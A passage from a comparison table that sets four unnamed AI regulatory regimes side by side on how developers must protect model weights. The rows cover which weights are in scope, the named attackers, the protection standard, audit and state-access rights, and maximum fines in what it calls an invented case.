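| Weights covered | Those of the model and of all derivatives the developer controls | Unreleased weights | Those of frontier models within the developer's control | Unreleased weights |
| Attackers named | Advanced persistent threats and "other sophisticated actors" | "Internal or external parties" | "Sophisticated actors" | "Internal or external parties" |
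| Standard | Reasonable protections, appropriate to the risks | No minimum; the developer must follow its own framework | Reasonable protections that appropriately reduce the risk of access or misuse leading to critical harm | No minimum; the developer must describe its practices in detail and follow its own framework |
| Checks | Yearly outside audit; attorney general can request the full protocol and audit report | No required audit; no special right for the state to see the full framework | No required audit; state officials can request the protocol with only the redactions federal law requires | No required audit; a state office may require developers to send it their frameworks |
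| Maximum fine in the invented case, first and repeat | $30 million and $90 million, if there is harm, theft or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million |
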